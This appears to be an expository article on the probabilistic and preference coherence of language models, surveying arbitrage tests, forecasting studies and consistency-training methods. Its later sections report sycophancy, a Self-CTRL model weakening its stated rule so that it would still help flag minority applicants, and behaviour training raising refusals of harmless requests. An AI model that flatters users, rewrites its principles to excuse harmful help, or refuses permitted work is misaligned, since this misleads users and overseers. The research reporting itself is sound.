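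Probabilities can conflict in a similar way. A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a made-up example with two-word sentences in which each word is "yes" or "no". Suppose the model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being "yes" and, if it is, gives the first word a 0.9 probability of being "yes". The probability of "yes yes" is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But suppose the model also gives the first word a 0.1 probability of being "yes" and, if it is, gives the second word a 0.1 probability of being "yes". The probability of the same sentence is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

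According to *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023), these conflicts can occur because masked models produce far more conditional probabilities than are needed to specify a joint distribution. A joint distribution over two yes-or-no words consists of four probabilities that must add up to 1, so only three can be set freely. A model that predicts from left to right produces exactly three: one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model produces four, because it predicts each word given each value of the other.

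*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested for such conflicts using loops of four texts. For example, "hot coffee" can be changed to "iced tea" through either "iced coffee" or "hot tea". At each step, the model's predictions imply a ratio between the probabilities of the new text and the old one. If a joint distribution exists, multiplying the ratios along either route must give the same result.

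In 300 random loops for each of five masked models, the average gap between the routes ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 on a logarithmic scale, so the results typically differed by a factor of about two. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had slightly larger gaps than the smaller ones. GPT-2, which predicts from left to right, had a gap of exactly zero because its predictions define a joint distribution over texts. Sana and colleagues warn that the biases in a masked model's single-word predictions may therefore differ from those in text produced by repeatedly replacing words.

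GPT-2's result concerns the probabilities of texts, not of the events they describe. GPT-OSS-120B also generates text from left to right, but its stock forecasts were incoherent when it answered each question separately. Andrews and Sarkar also asked it about two stocks on the same day. When they pooled the questions about each stock, the arbitrage profit equaled the larger of the two stocks' profits, because a bettor gained nothing by combining unconnected events. Adding 16 questions about both stocks together raised the average profit by about 0.0024 per unit staked, which is more than the entire average profit of 0.0021 in their original test with one stock.

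## How coherent models become without being trained for it

The best evidence that training selects a coherent policy came from small networks that learned to predict coin flips. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict text, and post-training then rewards them for responses that people or automatic graders prefer. Neither stage normally compares a model's answers to related questions, so any coherence has to arise as a by-product.

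### Fifteen models and fourteen questions

Andrews and Sarkar measured this by-product in 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next trading day. These events were all the combinations of four return bins except the impossible one and the certain one (2⁴ − 2). They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from 14 different users. Including the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers.

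The average arbitrage profit per unit staked ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would typically mean changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. Even the lowest average is too large to come from rounding, which could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the newer models may have seen the returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores. GPT-OSS-120B could not have seen them because it came out before the sample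 period.

Part of this correlation is automatic. Dragonevskiy, extending an earlier result, proves that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score whatever the outcome. In the rain example, changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the average score from 0.205 to 0.2025 if it rains, and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it doesn't. The gain is small, which helps explain why models can differ a hundredfold in coherence yet be about equally accurate.

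Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. Random noise explained little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions and averaging the repetitions barely reduced it. Logical connections between questions mattered more. Adding joint questions about two stocks had already raised the arbitrage profit, but it had also increased the number of questions, so they compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were connected. In the more connected sets, some of the joint probabilities had to add up to the probability of a single event. The added connections raised the profit by about 0.001 for questions about two stocks and 0.002 for questions about two days.

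Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the user to every question, and most of the notes increased incoherence, in the worst cases about tenfold. Incoherence rose most when the user expressed optimism or reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, but it also rose when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%.

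A number mentioned in a remark could make a model's probabilities incoherent by pulling all of them toward it. Suppose the model would otherwise assign a probability of 0.5 each to a stock rising and falling, and a remark that mentions 0.7 moves both answers a fifth of the way toward that number. Both become 0.54, so they add up to 1.08 instead of 1. If the remark had changed the model's view of the stock instead, one probability would have gone up and the other down.

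Relevant information did not reliably help either. A table of how often past returns fell in each bin made the forecasts more coherent, but a news headline about the company and instructions for producing the forecast each made them less coherent.

Putting an event and its opposite in the same query reduced incoherence, while pairing loosely related events increased it. GPT-OSS-120B is almost perfectly coherent when it gets all 14 questions together, but it did not learn during training to be as coherent when it gets them separately.

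These experiments cover only stock returns. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for the detailed work because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials, so other models may respond differently to remarks and grouping. They have not shown that the ranking of the 15 models would stay the same with different prompts.

### Events and their opposites

Similar failures also occur outside finance. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something, such as an exam, business venture or medical treatment, would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. For 14 of the models, the two answers added up to an average of between 104% and 117%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the averages were 95% and 92%. The discrepancy disappeared when the scenario stated the probability, so the models understood the question but went wrong when they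 had to estimate the probability themselves.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after post-training. Their figures give little evidence that post-training generally improves coherence. The average total moved closer to 100% in five models and further away in six. For Qwen3-14B, an excess of 16.1 points almost vanished, but for Llama-3.1-70B, a shortfall of 3.1 points became an excess of 12.2. Some models often failed to give a readable answer before post-training, so those comparisons are less certain. Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions.

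How coherent a model appears also depends on how researchers extract its probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. When they read the probabilities from the network's prediction of the next word, "yes" or "no", the sum of the two differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. When the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers, the average difference was 0.122. With the next-word method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases.

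They compared it with Jev, a commercial model whose developer trains it to output well-calibrated probabilities instead of text. Jev's average miss was only 0.064, but still about five times what its random variation would produce. Jev also gave three mutually exclusive labels probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Training for good probabilities seems to help, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm this.

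### A perfect predictor of two authors

These failures may occur because the models are too small or need more training. Dragonevskiy proves that incoherence also has another source, which would remain even if a model predicted its training text perfectly.

Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. Both are consistent, but the first always asserts a certain claim and the second always denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and casually 20% of the time, and the second does the reverse. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the first author wrote a given formal passage is 0.8. A perfect predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in formal text and 0.2 in casual text.

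A bettor can sell the model a $1 ticket on the claim for 80 cents by asking formally, then buy it back for 20 cents by asking casually. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 60 cents whether or not the claim is true, which is 0.30 per unit staked. In general, if each author uses their favored style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices differ by ρ. More data or a larger network can't remove this difference, because the model has to learn it to predict the text.

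The model is coherent within each style. It gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.2 in formal text, and the reverse in casual text. The contradiction appears only when the two styles are compared, and the training loss includes no such comparison.

One objection is that the model is right to give different probabilities for different wordings, because style is evidence about the author and a rational agent should give different probabilities when it has different evidence. Dragonevskiy agrees that this is correct for predicting the text, but replies that it isn't what a user wants. Asking a question casually provides no evidence about whether the claim is true. The model can't learn this from its training, because nothing there marks the two wordings as the same question.

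The reply seems right for a model that people use to answer questions. It also means that the fault lies in using a good answer to "what would the author of this text say?" as an answer to "is this true?" Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role in each batch of test questions, since it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. Changing the role can legitimately change the question, whereas changing the wording from formal to casual usually doesn't.

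Rewarding a model during post-training for correct answers to questions asked in many styles would bring its odds together across contexts, at least where the answer is known, because the truth of a claim doesn't depend on how someone asks about it. Dragonevskiy's conclusion that only a training term that compares answers across contexts can close the gap is therefore too strong for models that go through post-training.

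Dragonevskiy's measurements fit the theorem but don't establish that it explains them. In four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the median arbitrage profit within a single question format was below 0.05, the threshold below which Dragonevskiy had planned to drop the project. Across two formats, yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English, the average profit ranged from 0.02 to 0.15. Dragonevskiy looked into this difference only after the planned test came out negative.

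The largest of these models was almost fully coherent on capital cities. But on mountain heights and river lengths, bets on negations and paraphrases had median profits of 0.43 to 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5. One would expect this if wording matters most when the model doesn't know the answer.

### Rewards for accurate forecasts

Training on real outcomes replaces the question of what an author would write with the question of what will happen. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on about 52,000 forecasting questions that other models had written from news articles. They also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each news question, the model gave its best guess and a probability q that the guess was right. It then received the reward

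1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the guess was right, and −q² if it was wrong

The first 1 rewards accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score. If the guess has a probability p of being right, the expected value of the Brier part is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

For any given guess, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated probability q equals p, its actual chance of being right. Chandak and colleagues also tried each part of the reward alone. With accuracy alone, the model's stated probabilities became very poor. With the Brier part alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, compared with 4% for the combined reward.

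The reward scores each question separately, without comparing answers, but it can still improve coherence, as in the coin-flipping networks. This is because the true probabilities given the same information all come from one probability measure, so a forecaster who gets closer to them must eventually become more coherent.

The trained model became more coherent overall on questions about events up to 2028. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper's main text reports 44% on an arbitrage measure and its appendix reports 15%. According to the appendix, violations involving "and" fell by 75%, but those involving negation got worse. This suggests that rewarding accuracy doesn't improve coherence at the same rate for every logical relation.

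The consistency test came from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which also introduced a method for repairing forecasts directly. The forecaster answers several related questions, and the answers are replaced with adjusted ones that leave less room for arbitrage. This made forecasts more consistent on the relation used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other relations. Outcome training instead improves accuracy, and coherence follows as a result.

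### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

For most preferences, there are no outcomes to score against. Even so, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to the choices using the formula

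P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ uses the bell curve to convert the difference in utility into a probability. The formula better predicted the choices of models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models had circular preferences in under 1% of the sampled triples. Random choices would produce them in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular. The larger models also assigned gambles values closer to the average utility of the gambles' possible outcomes.

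Newer models also do well on this kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. But the paper also found that such preferences can fail to work as incentives, so a utility function that predicts a model's answers to forced choices may not predict its behavior elsewhere.

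Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' choices stay coherent when an outcome becomes slightly better or worse. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. People and another model checked these seven-step ladders, and 100 remained. Each tested model compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. When the alternative is the same, a coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

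On average, only 59.5% of the ladders' win rates satisfied this condition. In an example from slides by MINT, Ajayi and Chowdhury's laboratory, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared levels of human happiness with saving one alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose human happiness when the level rose from the third step to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh. A model has circular preferences if it prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to the alligator, and the alligator to step 4.

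When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. The table gives the results for eight models answering without written reasoning.

| Model | Better step chosen directly | Win rate never falls | Significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 97.7% | 71.9% | 89.6% |
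| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral-3B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge with scale, because GPT-5.4 did worse than its mini version and much worse than the small Ministral-3B. Written reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, but the mini version still came out ahead. But one family of three models is weak evidence against a trend across 23 models, and developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

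The measure can also be too strict or too lenient. It counts a fall from 95% to 90% as a failure, although the model still prefers the ladder's outcome both times and nobody could build a money pump from the change. But it counts a flat line as a success, so a model that always saves the alligator, however much human happiness is on offer, gets a perfect score. This probably raises Claude Opus 4.6's score, since its average win rates barely changed from one step to the next.

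The two sets of results are more compatible than they look, because a model can fit a single utility function quite well and still contradict itself somewhere on a large share of ladders. If a utility function predicts 94.4% of a model's choices and the exceptions occur independently, the chance that all seven comparisons on a ladder follow the function is 0.944⁷, or about 67%. The closeness to 59.5% may be a coincidence, since not every exception would make a win rate fall, and the studies used different outcomes and mostly different models. Mazeika's 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% rate of circles would mean about 207,000 circles.

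Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on personal freedom and religion, and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. Chawla and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the circular preferences they found. They point out that the training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that post-training then combines the judgments of many annotators. This would be the equivalent, for preferences, of the two-author theorem. Ajayi and colleagues' evidence is thin, though, because it includes only three ladders on personal freedom and one on religion.

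Tests of the formal axioms also give mixed results. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods almost exactly as if it were maximizing a utility function, but a test with only two goods and a limited number of budgets gives a model few chances to be inconsistent. He also cites *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tested all four axioms of expected utility and found widespread violations. It counted a violation of completeness whenever a model answered "undecidable" or changed its choice with the order of the options. For independence and continuity, it told the models to maximize money, so those results measure how consistently the models pursued a given goal rather than their own preferences.

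*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether five models had a stable ranking of seven moral principles. The models judged which of two violations was worse in 12 sets of short stories. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and story set, a single ranking matched the model's more frequent answer to each comparison. When the model also had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time, only 8 of the 60 passed. No model passed on all 12 sets.

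## Training a model to be consistent with itself

Consistency training adds the comparison between answers that ordinary training lacks. It rewards a model when its answers to related inputs agree or stand in a required relation. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a general form that covers many existing methods. A consistency function φ takes a group of inputs x₁ to xₙ, together with the model's outputs y₁ to yₙ, and gives the whole group a single score. Training tries to raise the average score:

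average of φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ), where the model produces each yᵢ from xᵢ alone

In the simplest version, φ depends on a relation R between inputs and a relation S between outputs. The score is −1 if R holds between the inputs but S does not hold between the outputs, and 0 otherwise.

For example, language models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. A tester can detect it without knowing the right answer, by asking the same question twice and changing only the opinion the user expresses. R then holds between prompts that differ only in that opinion, and S holds between answers with the same meaning. Such a requirement, that the output stay the same when some feature of the input changes, is an invariance.

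Logical relations require the outputs to change in a matching way. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. It should then reject the incompatible statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. They turn this into a rule that contradictory statements must receive contradictory verdicts. As written, the rule is too strong, because two incompatible statements can both be false. Both statements in the example are false, since Japan has had several emperors since Meiji and the Meiji era came after the feudal period. A model that correctly rejected both would score −1. The rule should only forbid accepting both.

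### Constraint, penalty or projection

Pres and colleagues combine φ with an ordinary training loss in three ways. The forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5 can illustrate all three.

A hard constraint allows only weights that make the two numbers add up to exactly 1. Training can't easily enforce this, because a yes-or-no condition doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Programs usually enforce hard constraints at decision time instead, by generating several candidate answers and discarding the inconsistent ones, so this computation isn't amortized.

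A penalty adds the inconsistency, multiplied by a strength λ, to the ordinary loss. Whether it can remove the inconsistency completely depends on how the inconsistency is measured. Suppose two probabilities should sum to 1, and the ordinary loss is their squared distance from 0.6 and 0.5. If the penalty is λ times the square of the excess over 1, then λ = 1 reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1.033 and λ = 10 reduces it to 1.005, but no finite λ reduces it to 1. If the penalty is λ times the arbitrage profit, which here is half the excess, λ = 0.2 brings the sum to exactly 1. This is because the slope of the squared penalty approaches zero as the excess shrinks, while the slope of the arbitrage profit stays the same until the excess is gone.

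A projection finds the consistent answers nearest to the model's own, in this example 0.55 and 0.45, and training then moves the model toward them. With language models, researchers usually approximate this by generating many answers, keeping the groups whose answers are consistent with each other, and training the model on those.

All three methods allow useless solutions, such as a model whose answers are too cautious to contradict each other. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training, or limiting how much consistency training can change the model.

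### Penalties that come with a guarantee

Andrews proposes taking the consistency function from representation theorems, which avoids mistakes like the rule about Meiji. The resulting penalty is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. He proposes three such penalties, including the arbitrage profit for probabilities, but does not train any models with them.

For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem about spending by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model has $10 for apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. The model chose each basket over the other when the other was $2 cheaper, so no utility function in which having more is better can fit both choices.

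Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how serious such a conflict is. A rejected basket counts as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of the budget, and the index is the largest e at which the conflict disappears. In the example the index is 0.8, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A penalty of zero normally guarantees that every purchase fits some utility function in which more is always better and returns diminish. The exception is when a rejected basket cost exactly the whole budget, which can hide a conflict. Andrews proves that this has probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

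A model could pass both tests and still fail to act on its probabilities. The remaining penalty, based on a 2015 theorem by Echenique and Saito, tests whether one probability measure and one utility function together account for the model's bets. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 40 cents. With $10, the model buys 12 rain tickets and 7 dry tickets. A risk-averse agent would buy more of the expensive ticket only if it thought rain at least 60% likely. When the prices are swapped and the model has $100, it buys 97 rain tickets and 102 dry tickets. A risk-averse agent would do this only if it thought rain at most 40% likely.

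These purchases pass Afriat's test because the larger one contains more of both tickets, but no single probability of rain fits both purchases. To measure the conflict, Andrews counts one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger when multiplied by e. The conflict disappears when e falls to 97/102, or about 0.95, so the penalty is about 0.05. If the penalty is zero, the model's bets fit one probability measure and one utility function with diminishing returns. This standard may be too strict, because it rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, which some people consider sensible.

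These guarantees cover only the answers the tester has collected. Further questions can reveal new contradictions, as the joint questions about two stocks did. A network that reaches zero on the training questions may not reach zero on new ones, since that depends on how it generalizes. Andrews suggests having a second model search for problems that expose new violations, and describing each problem in several ways so that conflicts between wordings count too.

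### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tested arbitrage profit as a training penalty. The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Control runs trained only on yes-or-no questions about facts. The other runs used the same data and added a penalty equal to the profit of a bettor who can combine only two claims, either a statement and its negation or the same statement in two question formats. If the model assigns the two claims probabilities p and q, the profit is |p + q − 1|/2 for a negation and |p − q|/2 for two formats.

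The second experiment added an anchor, a training term that ties answers to known truths by penalizing (p − t)², where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Statements about fictional objects had no anchor, since 0.5 is a reasonable answer to those. The table shows averages over four runs per column in the first experiment and ten in the second, with models tested on new statements.

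| | Before training | Experiment 1: facts only | Experiment 1: facts and penalty | Experiment 2: facts only | Experiment 2: facts, penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

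Without the anchor, the penalty nearly eliminated the profit from negations, but in half the runs, accuracy fell to chance on questions that required combining comparisons, such as "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C". Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every statement a probability of 0.5, which makes both profit formulas zero. In the other, its probabilities were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts.

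With the anchor, the profit was just as low and accuracy did not clearly fall. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard, and eight was the minimum Dragonevskiy had set in advance. But the anchor may not fully explain these results, because the second experiment also reduced the strength of the penalty from 1 to 0.3 and kept the best saved version of each run according to a score that included accuracy. Four extra runs at the original strength also did well, so the weaker penalty probably wasn't essential. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the anchor from that of choosing the best version.

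Another test used the anchor without the penalty. The profit from negations fell to 0.118, less than half the control's, because the anchor directly teaches the model to reject the negation of a true statement. The profit between formats was 0.137, no better than the control's, so the betting penalty seems to be needed for agreement between formats.

The results were less stable in a model with 7 billion weights. The profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but the runs failed Dragonevskiy's criteria for both accuracy and stability, and one of the four runs got only 51.3% of the facts right. In a small follow-up, halving the penalty or strengthening the anchor prevented the collapse. Each setting had only two runs, so this is weak evidence that the method works at that size. The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, from a different family of models, improving accuracy on facts from 77.6%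 to 82.2%.

Real text doesn't come with a list of logically related statements, so a bettor would have to find them. Dragonevskiy replaced the exact bettor with a small network that divided its stakes among four genuine opportunities and four decoys, without being told which were which. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on the genuine ones. The resulting model was about as coherent as before, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons was only 73.5%.

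An alternative that takes less compute is to leave the model untrained and move its answers to the nearest coherent ones each time. This raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of opposites but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on paraphrases. Accuracy can fall even though, by a theorem, such a move always improves the Brier score. Suppose a model gives two wordings of a true statement probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Averaging them to 0.4 improves the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.36, but the model then gets both wordings wrong instead of one.

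These are small experiments by a single author, on short sentences built from templates. Dragonevskiy wrote down the success criteria before each run but did not deposit them with an outside registry.

### From pairs to triples

Dragonevskiy predicted from the ladder theorem that training against bets on pairs of claims would improve coherence on new pairs but not on triples. The experiments tested two kinds of triples. A conjunction triple consists of A, B, and "A and B", and a transitivity triple consists of two comparisons and a third that follows from them.

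The prediction failed for conjunctions but held for transitivity. In the first experiment, the average profit on conjunctions was 0.070 before any training and 0.069 after training with the penalty. In the second experiment, the profit on transitivity fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, a tiny improvement in absolute terms because the model was already almost coherent on transitivity. The failure on conjunctions isn't evidence against the theorem, which describes what a bettor can exploit, not how a network generalizes.

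Training on facts alone made the model less coherent in both respects. In the first experiment, the profit on conjunctions rose to 0.118 and the profit on transitivity from 0.004 to 0.020. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding accurate forecasts made a model more coherent overall, so the effect of training for accuracy seems to depend on the questions and the scoring. Much of the benefit of the betting penalty on triples may come from preventing this damage.

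### Training on the model's own conclusions

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, used an older method without a consistency function. They trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences only place one object before or after another. Fifteen simulated authors wrote the texts for each model. Each author ordered the objects consistently, but the authors disagreed with one another about the order.

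The trained models were inconsistent, and some violated more than 15% of the transitivity relations. An earlier study, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, explains why. A model's confidence in each sentence follows the share of authors who assert it, and majority views can be inconsistent even when every author is consistent. For example, if three people rank options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

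Betz and Richardson then had each model repeatedly write texts that started from its own strong beliefs, and trained it on the sentences it wrote, adding four sentences from the original texts for every ten of the model's own. For example, a model that is confident that a comes before b and b before c may then work out, in writing, that a comes before c. Training on this sentence stores the conclusion in the weights, so the model is more confident in it when the question comes up by itself.

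Across 240 runs, this self-training reduced violations of transitivity and of the multiplication rule for probabilities, but it did not improve the overall measure of whether a model believes what its premises imply. In the earlier study, the models' beliefs became more informative as they became more coherent, so the models weren't becoming consistent by being noncommittal.

Self-training was also important when the models learned something new. Betz and Richardson taught each model a sentence that contradicted an assumption shared by all the authors. Models that continued self-training accepted the sentence and adjusted related beliefs without becoming much less coherent. When the models instead trained on the new sentence together with a fixed record of their old beliefs, violations of transitivity more than quadrupled. At least in this simple language, new information requires more training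 to keep a model coherent.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, train a model to agree with its own later answers. They give it a multiple-choice question and ask it to keep answering, with its earlier answers in view. Let θₙ be its probabilities for the next answer after n answers. A coherent agent's probabilities should satisfy the martingale property:

average of θₙ₊ₖ, given the first n answers = θₙ

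The agent can expect its probabilities to change, but it can't predict the direction. The Bayesian rule for coin flips, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), has this property. After heads, heads, tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.6. Another heads would raise this to 4/6 and a tails would lower it to 3/6, and the average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

The language model Llama-3.1-8B violated the property, as its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Kim and colleagues trained the model to match its predictions for earlier answers to its predictions for later ones, up to six answers ahead. As in temporal-difference learning, one of the model's own estimates serves as a fixed target for another. The training data came from a single set of commonsense questions, but the drift also fell on two other sets of questions and in a second model.

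Kim and colleagues also prove that if the KL divergence between any two of these predictions is at most ε, the remaining drift is at most a constant times √ε. To halve this bound, training has to reduce ε to a quarter of its value. The proof assumes that training compares predictions at every distance, but in the experiments it compared only nearby ones.

Consistency training doesn't necessarily improve the model's probabilities. Before the training, Llama answered 78.0% of the commonsense questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50.0% by the repeated-answer method. Adding five sample answers to the prompt brought this back to 78.0%. After the training, one sample answer was enough, so training replaced some of the decision-time computation. It had a mixed effect on how closely stated probabilities matched actual success rates. On a set of science questions, the average mismatch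 was 0.125 when the model answered directly. After training, it was 0.194 with one sample answer and 0.085 with five.

Like the betting penalty, the martingale property has a trivial solution. A model that always gives every option the same probability has no drift.

### Matching self-descriptions to behavior

Consistency training can also compare a model's behavior with its own description of that behavior. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) use two forms of this training. Explanation training changes the description to fit the behavior, and behavior training does the reverse.

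Their simplest test used 100 imaginary coins with different biases. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin, and to state the bias of 50 of them. It never saw the stated biases of the other 50. The researchers then applied explanation training to 40 of those coins and kept ten for testing. If the model produced h heads and t tails for a coin and stated a bias of p, its score was

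[h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

This score is highest when p equals the proportion of heads. For 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated bias of 0.7 scores −0.611 and a stated bias of 0.5 scores −0.693. A separate training term kept the flips from changing, so that the model couldn't improve its score by fitting them to its description.

On the ten test coins, R² between the stated biases and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 would mean every stated bias was exactly right, and 0 would be no better than stating the average bias for every coin. A comparison model given the true biases of the 40 training coins reached 0.62. The model had apparently learned something general about reporting its own behavior, although ten coins and one training run are not much evidence.

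Pres and colleagues then asked the model to describe how it handled sensitive requests, such as ones about hate speech or privacy. Simple consistency training often made it claim to follow vague principles such as "be safe", which almost any response could satisfy. The researchers prevented this by asking for specific criteria and having eight judges with conflicting ethical outlooks assess each response, since a vague rule is less likely to satisfy all of them. During behavior training, they also penalized refusals that the stated rule didn't call for, to stop the model from refusing everything.

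Another language model, Gemini, then wrote new requests that Llama would refuse according to the stated rules. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after explanation training. Behavior training instead made the model safer, reducing the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

Explanation training sometimes achieved consistency by weakening the rule. In one example, a user asked the model to read university applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the program's "traditional values". The original model stated a rule prohibiting discriminatory content but offered to help anyway. After explanation training, the model still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only things like instructions for suicide, recipes for illegal explosives and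 the home addresses of public figures. All eight judges found the original response inconsistent with its rule and the new one consistent.

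## Why a consistent model can still be wrong

The model that loosened its rule about discriminatory content became more consistent without behaving any better. Coherence guarantees neither true beliefs nor good aims.

A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is coherent and almost always wrong. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question passes every test that compares a statement with its negation, but tells us nothing. Other tests would catch this second forecaster, because if "rain with wind" and "rain without wind" each have a probability of 0.5, rain should have a probability of 1, not 0.5.

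Calibration is separate from coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Forecasts can be both coherent and calibrated and still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is coherent and calibrated, but never distinguishes a wet day from a dry one. Their average Brier score is 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

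Preferences can be coherent whatever the goal. A sales program that always prefers whichever option takes the most money from customers fits a utility function perfectly.

### When the majority answer is wrong

In majority-vote self-training, the model answers each question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one, whether or not that answer is correct. This often helps at first, because the most common answer is right more often than a single answer.

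He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how this training changes the probability p of the majority answer. If each round fully optimized the reward, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the previous policy, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

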